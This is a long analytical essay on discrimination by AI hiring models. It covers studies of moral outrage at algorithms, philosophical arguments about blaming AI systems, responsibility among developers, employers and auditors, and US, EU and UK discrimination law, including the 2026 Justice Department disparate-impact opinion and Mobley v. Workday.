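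These denials could be right in most individual cases even though the overall effect was real. Suppose that an attempt at persuasion reduces the proportion of choices that favour the old from 50% to 30%. Of every 100 choices, 70 now favour the young, but about 50 of those would probably have done so anyway. The experiment also concerned obvious attempts at persuasion, so it offers only indirect evidence about whether models can recognise the effects of someone's race or gender.

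If a model's explanation doesn't mention race, that is little evidence of whether the model has an attitude. A prejudiced person might conceal the influence of race or be unaware of it, but a simple statistical association would also go unmentioned.

### Short of hostility and contempt

A model is hostile to a group only if it aims to make things worse for the group's members. Models in these experiments assigned words to names, predicted characters' decisions and chose between outcomes, all of which they could do without such an aim. The best causal evidence comes from hiring decisions that favoured the groups people usually worry will face discrimination. Such decisions disadvantage white and male applicants, but a model can choose one candidate over another without contempt for the person it rejects.

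The rankings of lives come closest to contempt because they concern people's interests rather than their abilities. But the rankings depend heavily on forced choices, and they did not affect how well the models worked. The valuation studies also did not test whether changing a model's representation of a nationality or religion would change how much it valued the lives of people in that group.

A better test would give a model the same task for clients from different groups, where the client's competence didn't matter. If the model gave one group worse help across many tasks and wordings, and the difference disappeared when researchers neutralised the model's representation of that group, a narrow association between words would be a poor explanation for the difference.

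## Who is to blame for an unintended disparity?

A hiring model can give lower scores to applicants with typically Black names even when nobody involved feels hostility or contempt toward Black people. Rejected applicants might still blame the model, the employer that used it, the company that built it, or an auditor who missed the disparity. Psychologists have studied how people react to such cases, and philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to blame the model.

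### Less outrage at software

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies of how people react to sex discrimination in hiring. In most of them, participants read about a technology company whose first round of screening gave women lower ratings than men. Some read that a self-learning program gave the ratings, and others that a human-resources specialist did.

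In the first study, 230 Americans judged how much prejudice motivated the screener, for example whether it was sexist or disliked women. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the program an average rating of 54 and the specialist 72. Participants also thought the program discriminated less (80 versus 89), although both treated women the same way.

In the second study, outrage among 770 participants averaged 61 for the program's actions and 73 for the specialist's, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Differences in perceived prejudice statistically accounted for the whole gap. The researchers recruited more people after the first 240 showed no clear difference in outrage. This practice makes a false positive more likely, but the final result is much too strong for that to explain it. Five replications also found less outrage at algorithms than at people, with differences ranging from 0.26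 standard deviations in a British sample of about 1,500 people to 0.80 in a small study of racial discrimination.

Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger difference, so ignorance about AI doesn't seem to explain it.

Bigman and colleagues tested whether perceived motives cause the outrage by trying to change those motives. In one study, outrage at a program averaged 5.83 out of 7 when its programmers worked for a company known to be hostile to women, and 4.96 when they worked for an egalitarian one. A human discriminator scored 5.85. However, participants may have been angry at the sexist company itself. Another study described the program either as humanlike, with tastes of its own, or as a calculating tool. Participants saw the humanlike version as more prejudiced (60 against 46), but outrage was about 52 in both cases.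 The researchers suggest that people are also more forgiving towards humanlike machines, which would cancel the effect of the perceived prejudice. That is possible, but they had predicted more outrage at the humanlike version, so the causal role of motive is less certain than the company study suggests.

Employers don't clearly avoid anger by using software. Before hearing of any discrimination, participants in the third study were angrier at a company that screened applicants with a program than at one that used a person (24 against 11). After they heard of it, the figures were 65 and 60, which is not a significant difference. In a later study of 225 men, participants found the company less liable for intentional discrimination when a program rather than a person was responsible (49 against 67). But the researchers had told them that such a claim requires intent, so they may reasonably have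 rated the company less liable because the evidence of intent was weaker.

These stories were about screening programs, and nobody seems to have published a replication with chatbots. People might attribute more prejudice to a chatbot because it talks like a person, though the study of the humanlike program suggests they wouldn't necessarily be angrier.

In the closest follow-up, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a discriminatory explanation for a decision increased blame for an AI system's developer and user, but not for the system itself. The paper suggests people may underreact to discrimination by algorithms, but participants may instead have blamed those who could have known better. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes the wider evidence as mixed. People sometimes judge a machine's mistakes more harshly because they expect it to be competent, yet they blame service robots less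 than the firms that deploy them.

Most of this research studies onlookers, but *For Me or Against Me?* examined people who had received an unfavourable decision themselves. They too reacted less negatively when the decision came from AI, because they thought AI was fairer. Those decisions were not necessarily discriminatory. Still, an applicant who assumes that software is fair is less likely to suspect that outcomes differ by applicants' names, or to ask anyone to check.

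### Agents and moral agents

If software can't deserve blame, less outrage would be appropriate. The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three minimal conditions for being an agent. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three. So do many animals and, List argues, companies and some AI systems.

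But animals don't deserve blame, so List sets a higher standard for responsibility. A responsible agent must be able to judge right from wrong and respond to that judgement. It must also have control over its choices and the information to assess them.

A model that only answers "yes" or "no" to single CVs may not even be a minimal agent, because it has no obvious goal. A hiring agent that keeps notes comes closer, but if it sees only one version of each CV, it lacks information it would need to be responsible for the name gap. A recruiter with an unconscious bias may be in much the same position until someone shows her the pattern.

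Resenting a hiring model also seems difficult to justify. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that we resent people for the ill will or indifference they show towards us. We stop resenting someone when we learn that they hurt us by accident. We also don't resent small children, because they can't yet understand what they owe to others. A hiring model seems more like the child than the person who caused harm by accident, because there is no good evidence that it takes account of applicants' interests.

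### What blaming a system could achieve

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that blaming a system can make sense even if it isn't blameworthy. They assume that many AI systems are agents in List's minimal sense, and ask which useful effects blame would still have. Blame could not give a system what it deserves by making it suffer, since present systems probably feel nothing. But a system could learn from blame as feedback, and people who blame it can still protest, show which norms they hold and discuss what went wrong.

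In an example from Altehenger and Menges, a robot waiter serves white customers before everyone else. A customer who objects shows the others that she rejects racism and is on their side, whether or not the robot understands her. Altehenger and Menges point out that people also condemn slaveholders who died long ago and cannot answer or change.

This comparison shows that the target of blame doesn't have to respond. But the slaveholders were capable of understanding when they acted, so the comparison doesn't show that we can blame something that never had that capacity. The customer could also make the same protest by telling the manager that the restaurant shouldn't use such a robot.

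Altehenger and Menges claim only that we have some reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons can outweigh. They accept that blaming a system may distract from a designer or company that is really at fault. They reply that sometimes no one else is to blame, and that sometimes the culprit is absent while the victim needs support at once. The second reply suits the restaurant example better than the CV example. Applicants rarely witness the decision, and they usually know which employer rejected them, so they gain little by blaming the model.

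### Can something without feelings be a moral agent?

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms can't be moral agents because they don't feel. A "moral zombie" would behave exactly as a person does, giving to charity or insulting a neighbour, but would have no experiences. According to Véliz, it couldn't understand what it means to hurt someone, because that requires some experience of pain. Its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. It therefore couldn't act for moral reasons, and nobody could properly blame it for failing to.

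Some of Véliz's supporting claims now look doubtful. She writes that algorithms can't be persuaded by reasons or decline the work they were built for, but language models now refuse some requests and often revise their answers when a user argues with them. Véliz could reply that these models are following learned patterns that only stand in for moral reasons. She also says that we don't feel moral outrage against algorithms. Bigman and colleagues' participants reported a good deal of outrage, though they were asked about the program's actions rather than the program itself.

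Companies are a harder case for her because they feel nothing, yet people hold them responsible. She could answer that a company's employees have feelings and can understand harm on its behalf. List thinks what matters is whether the company as a whole can respond to moral reasons, by whatever means, and he thinks an AI system could in principle do the same. They disagree mainly about future systems, since List accepted in 2021 that existing ones might not meet his conditions.

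Véliz also worries that if people blame algorithms, those who design, commission and audit them may escape blame and take less care. This worry doesn't depend on her view of feeling, and it applies to any system whose developer or user could have prevented the harm.

### Developer, deployer and auditor

List argues that people are responsible for what an AI system does only if they played a relevant part, such as designing it, authorising its use or operating it. He compares developers to parents, who help shape their children but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison is too generous to developers of hiring models, who can test a model thousands of times before selling it and retrain it afterwards.

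Causing a disparity is not enough to deserve blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will probably feel terrible, and we would think less of him if he didn't, but we don't blame him. Similarly, a developer might train a model with reasonable care and still produce one that treats people differently based on their names, in a way its tests don't detect. An employer that relied on those tests would also have helped cause the disparity without being at fault.

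A driver whose brakes fail is to blame if he never had them checked. Audits have found gaps between demographic groups in so many AI models that a developer or large employer can hardly call another gap unforeseeable. How much each should check depends on what it can do. A developer can run one large test for all its customers. A shop that hires three people a year can't reasonably run thousands of paired tests, but it can ask the vendor for results.

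Testing a model carelessly does little to excuse an employer for a disparity. A test of only 50 pairs could easily miss a gap of six percentage points, so an employer that stopped there would have little reason to think the model treated the names equally.

An auditor usually does not build the model or decide whether to use it, so it is responsible for testing the model well and reporting the results honestly. If the auditor tests only interview decisions and then calls the whole system fair, it shares the blame when the same model suggests lower salaries for women.

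Responsibility can also be unclear when several organisations are involved. List discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but no individual bore as much legal responsibility as the disaster seemed to call for. List would have held the company itself responsible. With a hiring model, the developer may assume that employers test for disparities, employers may assume that the developer has done so, and the auditor may check only what its contract covers. Each lapse may be minor, and no single company is responsible for them all. If the three had agreed in advance who would test for what, it would be much easier to say who had failed.

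### Keeping the model after an audit

Suppose an audit finds the name gap and the employer keeps using the model unchanged. The employer now knows what it is doing to applicants. If 1,000 people with distinctively Black names apply each month, and the model advances 34% of them instead of the 40% it would advance if they had white names, about 60 fewer of them reach the next round each month.

The employer may still not intend this, in the sense of aiming at it. It may want only cheap, fast screening and be pleased if the gap disappeared. But people can be at fault without wishing anyone harm. Véliz quotes the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who counts indifference to morally relevant facts as a lack of good will. Before the audit, the employer didn't know the relevant fact. If it now knows that it could easily avoid the loss and doesn't bother, it is treating the applicants' interests as hardly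 worth considering, which is indifference and, on several theories, also disrespect.

Bridewell and colleagues observe that prejudiced people typically resist facts stubbornly, whereas an AI system can't correct its judgements until someone reprograms or retrains it. By that standard, an employer who ignores a sound audit behaves more like a prejudiced person than the AI system does.

Delay alone doesn't prove indifference, because it takes time to confirm a result and test a replacement. The employer's response to other faults is better evidence. If it replaced a model within a week for overlooking graduates of a university it favours, but left the name gap alone for a year, it would be hard to believe that it gave Black applicants' interests equal weight.

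If employers could be blamed only for disparities they knew about, they could avoid blame by never commissioning an audit. So an employer that avoids testing because it suspects what it would find is no better than one that ignores an audit's results, and may be worse, because it also prevents anyone else from acting on the findings. An employer that has never considered that its system might treat groups differently is careless, but doesn't show the same disregard.

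The same reasoning applies to the developer once it learns of the gap, and the developer's decision affects more people. An auditor usually can't withdraw the model, but it can refuse to describe the model as fair and insist that its client see the result.

### When there is no better option

An employer might keep a model because every alternative is worse. Suppose the model has a gap of two percentage points, other models have larger gaps, and the employer's own recruiters have a gap of four. Black applicants would lose more interviews if the employer went back to its recruiters. An employer that keeps the model for this reason is responding to the disparity, even though an outsider would see the same decisions as before.

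So continued use after an audit is evidence of indifference, but doesn't prove it. We also need to know what the employer would do if a better option appeared. One manager may keep the model reluctantly and test each new release. Another may never have read the audit and would have kept the model whatever the results. Both make the same choice, and it may be the right one, but only the first shows any concern for the applicants.

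An employer can't claim that it has no better option if it hasn't looked for one. It could assign people to review borderline rejections, interview more applicants, or stop using the model for the jobs where the gap is largest. Some of these measures cost money, and "no better option" sometimes means only that the employer would rather not pay. Whether the cost is a good excuse depends on how large it is compared with what the applicants lose.

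The claim can also be true of the deployer but not the developer. Karvonen and Marks reduced gaps by altering models' internal activity, which an employer can't do if it only sends CVs to a model hosted elsewhere. Its best option may be to keep using the model for now and press the developer to correct it. If the developer could easily do so and doesn't, it deserves most of the blame for the continuing gap.

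## How does the law treat disparities without intent?

An employer's liability under discrimination law doesn't always match how much blame it deserves. In the United States, some discrimination claims require proof of intent, while others depend on the effects of what an employer did. Since 2025 federal agencies have been trying to narrow the claims based on effects. In Europe and the United Kingdom, even direct discrimination doesn't require a bad motive.

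### Effects under Title VII, purpose under the Constitution

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a power company that required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded more Black people than white people, and neither had much to do with how well someone did the job. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. In the ruling that gave rise to disparate-impact liability, the Court held that the company had still violated Title VII, because Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices and not only the motives behind them.

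The Court interpreted the Constitution differently, holding in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that unequal effects alone don't violate the guarantee of equal protection, which binds governments but not private companies. A challenger must prove a discriminatory purpose. In that case, Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had challenged a test of verbal ability that they failed far more often than white applicants did. Three years later, in *Feeney*, the Court upheld Massachusetts's preference for veterans on the same basis, even though more than 98% of the state's veterans were men.

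Suppose a city uses a hiring model to screen police recruits and doesn't know that the model marks down applicants with distinctively Black names. Under *Davis*, the city hasn't violated the Constitution. But Title VII also covers public employers, so rejected applicants could bring a disparate-impact claim. If they won, they would mainly get back pay and an order to change the practice. Only victims of intentional discrimination can claim compensation for distress and, from a private employer, punitive damages.

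### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and courts now assess a claim in three steps. First, the applicant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example because it predicts who will do the job well (National Women's Law Center, 2026). If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a practice that would serve the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

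A paired test would help an applicant prove causation. But the test uses invented applicants, and a court would want to know how the model treated the employer's real ones. The gap between groups of real applicants could be larger or smaller than the gap the test finds between names, because the groups who apply may differ in qualifications.

Title VII normally requires an applicant to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity. But if the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. An applicant who can't tell which feature of their CV lowered their score could therefore try to challenge the model as a whole.

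An employer can't defend a biased screening stage by correcting the totals later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 54% of Black candidates passed a written exam for promotion, compared with about 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court still allowed Black candidates who had failed the exam to sue, because Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete.

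At the second step, an employer might show that a model's scores predict performance well, even if the part of the score that depends on the applicant's name predicts nothing. The third step is then crucial, because the applicant could propose using the same model with the name gap removed. Such an alternative may well exist, since Karvonen and Marks's edited models kept most of their abilities, but it wouldn't be available to an employer that can't edit the model it uses.

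### The Justice Department's narrower test

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. The opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII is unconstitutional.

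The Office reasons that almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so employers who can be liable for those effects alone have an incentive to adjust their decisions by race to even out the results. The Constitution forbids the government from discriminating by race, and in the Office's view it also forbids the government from pressuring private employers to do so.

The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. The Office takes this as proof that the threat of liability drives employers to discriminate. The case also suggests that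 Title VII already restrains employers who respond in that way, which weakens the argument that the doctrine must be cut back.

The Office would keep disparate-impact liability only to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It would treat any practice that is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose as a business necessity, and would presume that familiar requirements such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. The applicant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and identify an alternative that works equally well and costs no more.

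Most employers could easily meet this standard for a CV-screening model. But the Office also thinks that refusing an equally effective alternative can be a sign of discriminatory purpose. If a vendor offered a free update that removed the name gap without making the model less accurate, and an employer turned it down, a rejected applicant would have a plausible argument even under the narrower test. That argument might well fail, because the Office maintains that only practices with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. If the update were expensive, the applicant would almost certainly lose.

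The presumption in favour of employers is hard to reconcile with the statute's history. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled that employers only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and workers then had to persuade the court that it was inadequate. Congress overrode that part of the decision in 1991 and required employers to "demonstrate" business necessity. Presuming that common selection methods are job-related would return some of that burden to workers.

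Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson have written a reply, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the doctrine has never required racial proportionality, and that the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They also accuse the Office of ignoring decades of Supreme Court decisions that apply and uphold disparate-impact liability. But when the Court extended disparate impact to housing in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), it warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. The three-step procedure already requires more than a statistical disparity, so the disagreement is over how much more the Constitution requires.

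### Can white applicants bring these claims?

Several recent audits found that models favoured Black names, so a white applicant might sue. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Title VII gives members of majority and minority groups the same protection, and that courts may not set a higher standard of proof for majority-group plaintiffs. *Ames* concerned disparate treatment, but the Office of Legal Counsel thinks the same reasoning applies to disparate impact. Some scholars, however, have argued that only historically disadvantaged groups can bring disparate-impact claims.

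If the Office is right, US law, unlike the prevailing philosophical view of indirect discrimination, doesn't require an unequal burden to reflect past discrimination. A model that rewarded rare names, and so accidentally favoured Black applicants, could then be as open to challenge as one that penalised those names.

### What the agencies can and can't change

The opinion is not a court ruling. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. An applicant must file a complaint with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but can sue even if the agency declines to pursue the case.

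The EEOC's withdrawal still matters to applicants, because they rarely know that software rejected them and few can afford an expert to analyse a model. The agency can investigate an employer's records before anyone sues, whereas a private plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before seeing those records.

The EEOC also plans to withdraw its main guidance, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which it adopted with three other federal bodies in 1978. The Guidelines are the source of the four-fifths rule. They also set out how employers should validate a selection method that has unequal effects, by providing evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that one type of validation study requires 34 "essential" items of documentation, more than most employers can reasonably manage. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw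 Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent a proposed withdrawal to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes a plan to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, which include the validation framework.

The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations, citing the Justice Department's opinion. None of this changes Title VII's requirement that employers justify practices with unequal effects. As of March 2026, the National Law Review (2026) described Title VII as applying to AI hiring tools as it does to any other selection procedure. But withdrawing the Guidelines would leave employers and courts with less agreement about what counts as a good justification.

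On 7 August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, announced in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims of any kind. It had previously brought them under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending, and under its general power to act against unfair business practices. It now believes neither law authorised them. The FTC has also relaxed some of the obligations it had imposed on car dealers in earlier settlements, but it will still pursue lenders who discriminate intentionally. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* lists similar moves by the federal agencies for housing and consumer finance.

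The FTC also objects to a common way of measuring disparities. When investigators don't know people's race, they often estimate it from surnames and addresses, and critics say this method has high error rates for racial minorities. Paired tests partly avoid this problem because the auditor chooses the names, but finding out how many real applicants lost interviews still requires data on those applicants.

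### Can there be unlawful intent without a disparity?

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about whether people can prove intentional discrimination by a public body without showing that their group did disproportionately badly. The case concerns four selective middle-school programmes in Montgomery County, Maryland. The school district changed the programmes' admissions criteria after consultants reported in 2016 that Black and Hispanic students were under-represented. According to the Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Asian American students' share of invitations to one programme fell from 45.6% in the three years before the change to 31.5% in the three years after it.

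The district later introduced a lottery for students who scored at or above the 85th percentile on a standardised test, compared with students at schools with similar levels of poverty. The required score therefore varied by school. The association, a group of parents, calculates that students at the schools with the least poverty had to reach the district's 93rd percentile to enter the lottery for the science programmes, while those at the poorest schools needed only the 60th. Many Asian American students attend schools with little poverty, and the parents allege that the district designed the lottery to admit fewer of them.

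The Montgomery County Board of Education denies this. Its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) presents the policy as a response to the COVID-19 pandemic. The board's lawyers call the policy a "colorblind lottery", according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026).

The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students were not under-represented compared with their share of applicants. The Association for Education Fairness argues that this is the wrong comparison because the Constitution protects individuals, not groups. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether a group must be under-represented in this way before they will consider evidence of intent. The First and Fourth Circuits require it, and the Second and Third Circuits don't.

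To see why the comparison matters, suppose a group makes up 30% of a school's applicants and gets 45% of the places. The school changes its rules to reduce that share, and the share falls to 32%. The group's share of places is still larger than its share of applicants, but some of its members have lost places they would have had under the old rules.

The same thing could happen with a hiring model. If an employer's Black applicants were better qualified on average than its white ones, a model could mark down every applicant with a Black-sounding name and still advance 40% of each group. An auditor who compared only these rates would find nothing wrong, but a paired test would show that individual applicants were losing interviews because of their names.

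If the parents won, a public body could no longer defeat a claim that it acted for a racial purpose simply by pointing to a favourable total. The parents would still have to prove that the district had such a purpose, so unintended disparities wouldn't become unconstitutional. The constitutional rule also doesn't bind private employers.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main American case about AI hiring software began in 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to process applications. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

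In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because his complaint didn't give enough reason to think that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, but she allowed his disparate-impact claims to continue. Workday had argued that it wasn't the employer, but Lin accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated some of their traditional screening of applicants to it. A developer can therefore face a claim under employment law even if it doesn't hire the people its system assesses. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age-discrimination claim.

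On 22 June 2026 the judge mostly refused to dismiss the plaintiffs' latest additions to the case, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law didn't protect people in other states who applied for jobs outside California. She ruled that the law could apply because Workday allegedly took part in unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities by relying on proxies such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the correct procedure to add it.

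Claims Journal quotes Workday as saying that its technology considers only qualifications and that the company tests its products rigorously. No court has decided whether the software discriminates, and the rulings so far concern only which claims may proceed.

The Justice Department's opinion is a limited threat to this case. The Office of Legal Counsel left age discrimination out of its analysis because the Constitution gives governments more freedom to classify people by age than by race. The disability and California claims rest on other laws. The Title VII claims by Black applicants and women are most at risk if a court adopts the Office's test.

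### State laws

States differ on whether AI discrimination must be intentional to be illegal. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers or applicants because of a protected trait, and from using postcodes as a proxy for such traits. A Texas law that took effect the same month prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and specifies that a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. The name gap could therefore violate the Illinois law even if nobody intended it, but proving a violation of the Texas law would require further evidence of intent.

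California and New Jersey rely mainly on their general discrimination laws. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's employment law to automated decision systems. New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that set out how disparate-impact claims work under state law, including claims about automated tools.

As passed, Colorado's 2024 AI act went further, requiring developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. Legislators then postponed its start from February to June 2026 while they argued about how far to cut it back, and President Trump criticised the act in an executive order in December 2025. Later amendments may have changed the requirements described here.

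### Indirect discrimination in Europe and the United Kingdom

European Union (EU) law and Britain's Equality Act 2010 both prohibit indirect discrimination. A claimant must show that an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage. The employer can then justify the practice by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary (EU) or proportionate (Britain). A useful practice can still fail this test. For example, a court can accept fast screening as a legitimate aim but find that the employer should have chosen a method that harmed the group less.

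A claimant doesn't have to explain why the disparity exists. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills assessment to be eligible for promotion. Ethnic-minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants needed to prove only that the assessment put them at a disadvantage, not why it did. This helps people who challenge a language model, because even its developer may not know why it responds as it does.

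European courts can also shift the burden of proof to an employer whose system is opaque. In *Danfoss* (1989), employees of a Danish company couldn't tell how it set their pay supplements, and women earned less on average than men. The European Court of Justice held that the company had to prove that its pay system didn't discriminate. An employer that can't explain its hiring model might face a similar burden once applicants have evidence of a disparity.

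### Direct discrimination without hostility

An employer generally can't justify direct discrimination by pointing to a legitimate aim, so a lot depends on which category a court chooses.

In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided by three votes to two that a council had directly discriminated by sex, even though it only wanted to help people who had retired. The council gave free entry to its swimming pool to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so the council let her in free and charged him 75p. The court found direct discrimination because Mr James would have got in free but for his sex. The council's criterion didn't mention sex, but it relied on a pension age that was different for men and women.

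The Court of Justice also recognised in *CHEZ* (2015) that direct discrimination can occur without hatred. In a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, an electricity company had installed its meters six or seven metres above the ground, too high for customers to read. Elsewhere it put them below two metres. The company said it was trying to prevent tampering. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most of the residents. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court, but saw the company's assumption that Roma people were responsible for the tampering as a sign of stereotyping. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and wasn't Roma, but the Court held that she could bring a claim because the practice disadvantaged her too.

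This is close to the case of a white applicant whom a model scores lower because his name sounds Black. Being white wouldn't be an obstacle to his claim if he could show that he was rejected because of how the model responded to his apparent race.

Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth use British cases such as *James* to argue that some algorithms discriminate directly. They say an algorithm can do so by relying on a criterion that is inseparable from a protected trait, even if its developers never chose that criterion and had no wish to disadvantage anyone. For example, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned had learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to downgrade graduates of two women's colleges. The developers hadn't programmed it to consider sex, but the college criterion was inseparable from sex because only women attend women's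 colleges.

Names are harder to fit into this argument because they are imperfect proxies for race. A claimant would have a better case for direct discrimination if they could show that the model inferred race and lowered the score because of it. Proving this would require access to the model, or a court willing to infer it from a paired test.

British law also recognises that people can discriminate directly without knowing it. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the House of Lords held that an interviewer who is unconsciously influenced by a candidate's race has still treated that candidate less favourably because of it. This ruling helps answer the objection that a model didn't "mean" to discriminate. But the judges were considering human decision-makers, and a court could decline to extend their reasoning to software.

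### Facebook's job advertisements

Two European equality bodies have examined Facebook's system for showing job advertisements, which produced a gender disparity that nobody requested. The campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements on Facebook without targeting men or women. Facebook's algorithm, which estimates who is likely to respond to an advertisement, showed those for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women.

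In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated on the basis of sex. France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and gave the company three months to report what it would do. Both bodies considered the practice indirect discrimination. Neither can issue a binding judgment, and Meta disputed the French decision.

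A woman who never sees an advertisement for a mechanic can't apply, whatever her interests, and her absence gives the system more evidence that women don't respond. This is true even if, as Meta could argue, its system only reflects what users like to click on. Mechanics are mostly men, so men may well respond more often to such an advertisement. The two bodies didn't need to find that anyone at Meta intended to exclude women.

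They also didn't need to decide whether the discrimination was direct. Many users tell Facebook their sex, and the algorithm can probably infer it for others. If a user's stated or inferred sex affected whether they saw an advertisement, Adams-Prassl and colleagues' argument would support a finding of direct discrimination, which Meta couldn't defend by pointing to a legitimate aim.

### Whose intent counts when a model decides?

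In the United States, a disparate-treatment claim still requires proof that someone intended to discriminate. Courts usually infer intent from what people wrote, how they treated others and whether their explanations kept changing. The FTC is confident that judges can detect a discriminatory motive behind a neutral policy without relying on disparate-impact law. That may be true when a manager is hiding such a motive, but a hiring model may treat groups differently without anyone having one.

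Courts could treat a model's use of race as the employer's own policy. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more into their pensions because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful disparate treatment, even though the employer was not hostile to women and was right about the average. A written rule that deducted points for Black names would also be unlawful, even if the employer meant well, and a model that has learned to deduct those points applies much the same rule. The comparison is imperfect because the employer in *Manhart* knew what its policy was, whereas an employer may not know what a model has learned.

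A court could also compare the model with a biased subordinate. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about discrimination against a military reservist, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a prejudiced supervisor influences a dismissal, even if the manager who makes the final decision has no prejudice. A hiring model can influence an unsuspecting manager in the same way. But the supervisor intends the harm, so the comparison works only if a court attributes something like intent to the model.

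Courts have a firmer basis for finding liability when a defendant knew about a disparity. In *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a school can be liable for sex discrimination if it responds with deliberate indifference to severe harassment it knows about between students, even if it didn't want the harassment. An employer that ignores a sound audit showing a disparity seems similar, as does a developer that keeps selling the model unchanged. However, *Davis* concerned a different statute, and *Feeney* makes it hard to argue that knowing about an effect amounts to a discriminatory purpose. An audit would still be useful evidence, especially if the employer gave a poor explanation for doing nothing.

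In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should judge AI systems by objective standards, instead of looking for a machine's intentions, and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. They worry that companies could otherwise escape liability by replacing human agents, who have intentions, with software that has none. The law already applies objective standards to people in many situations. It sometimes presumes that they intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, and negligence depends on whether they took as much care as a reasonable person would have.

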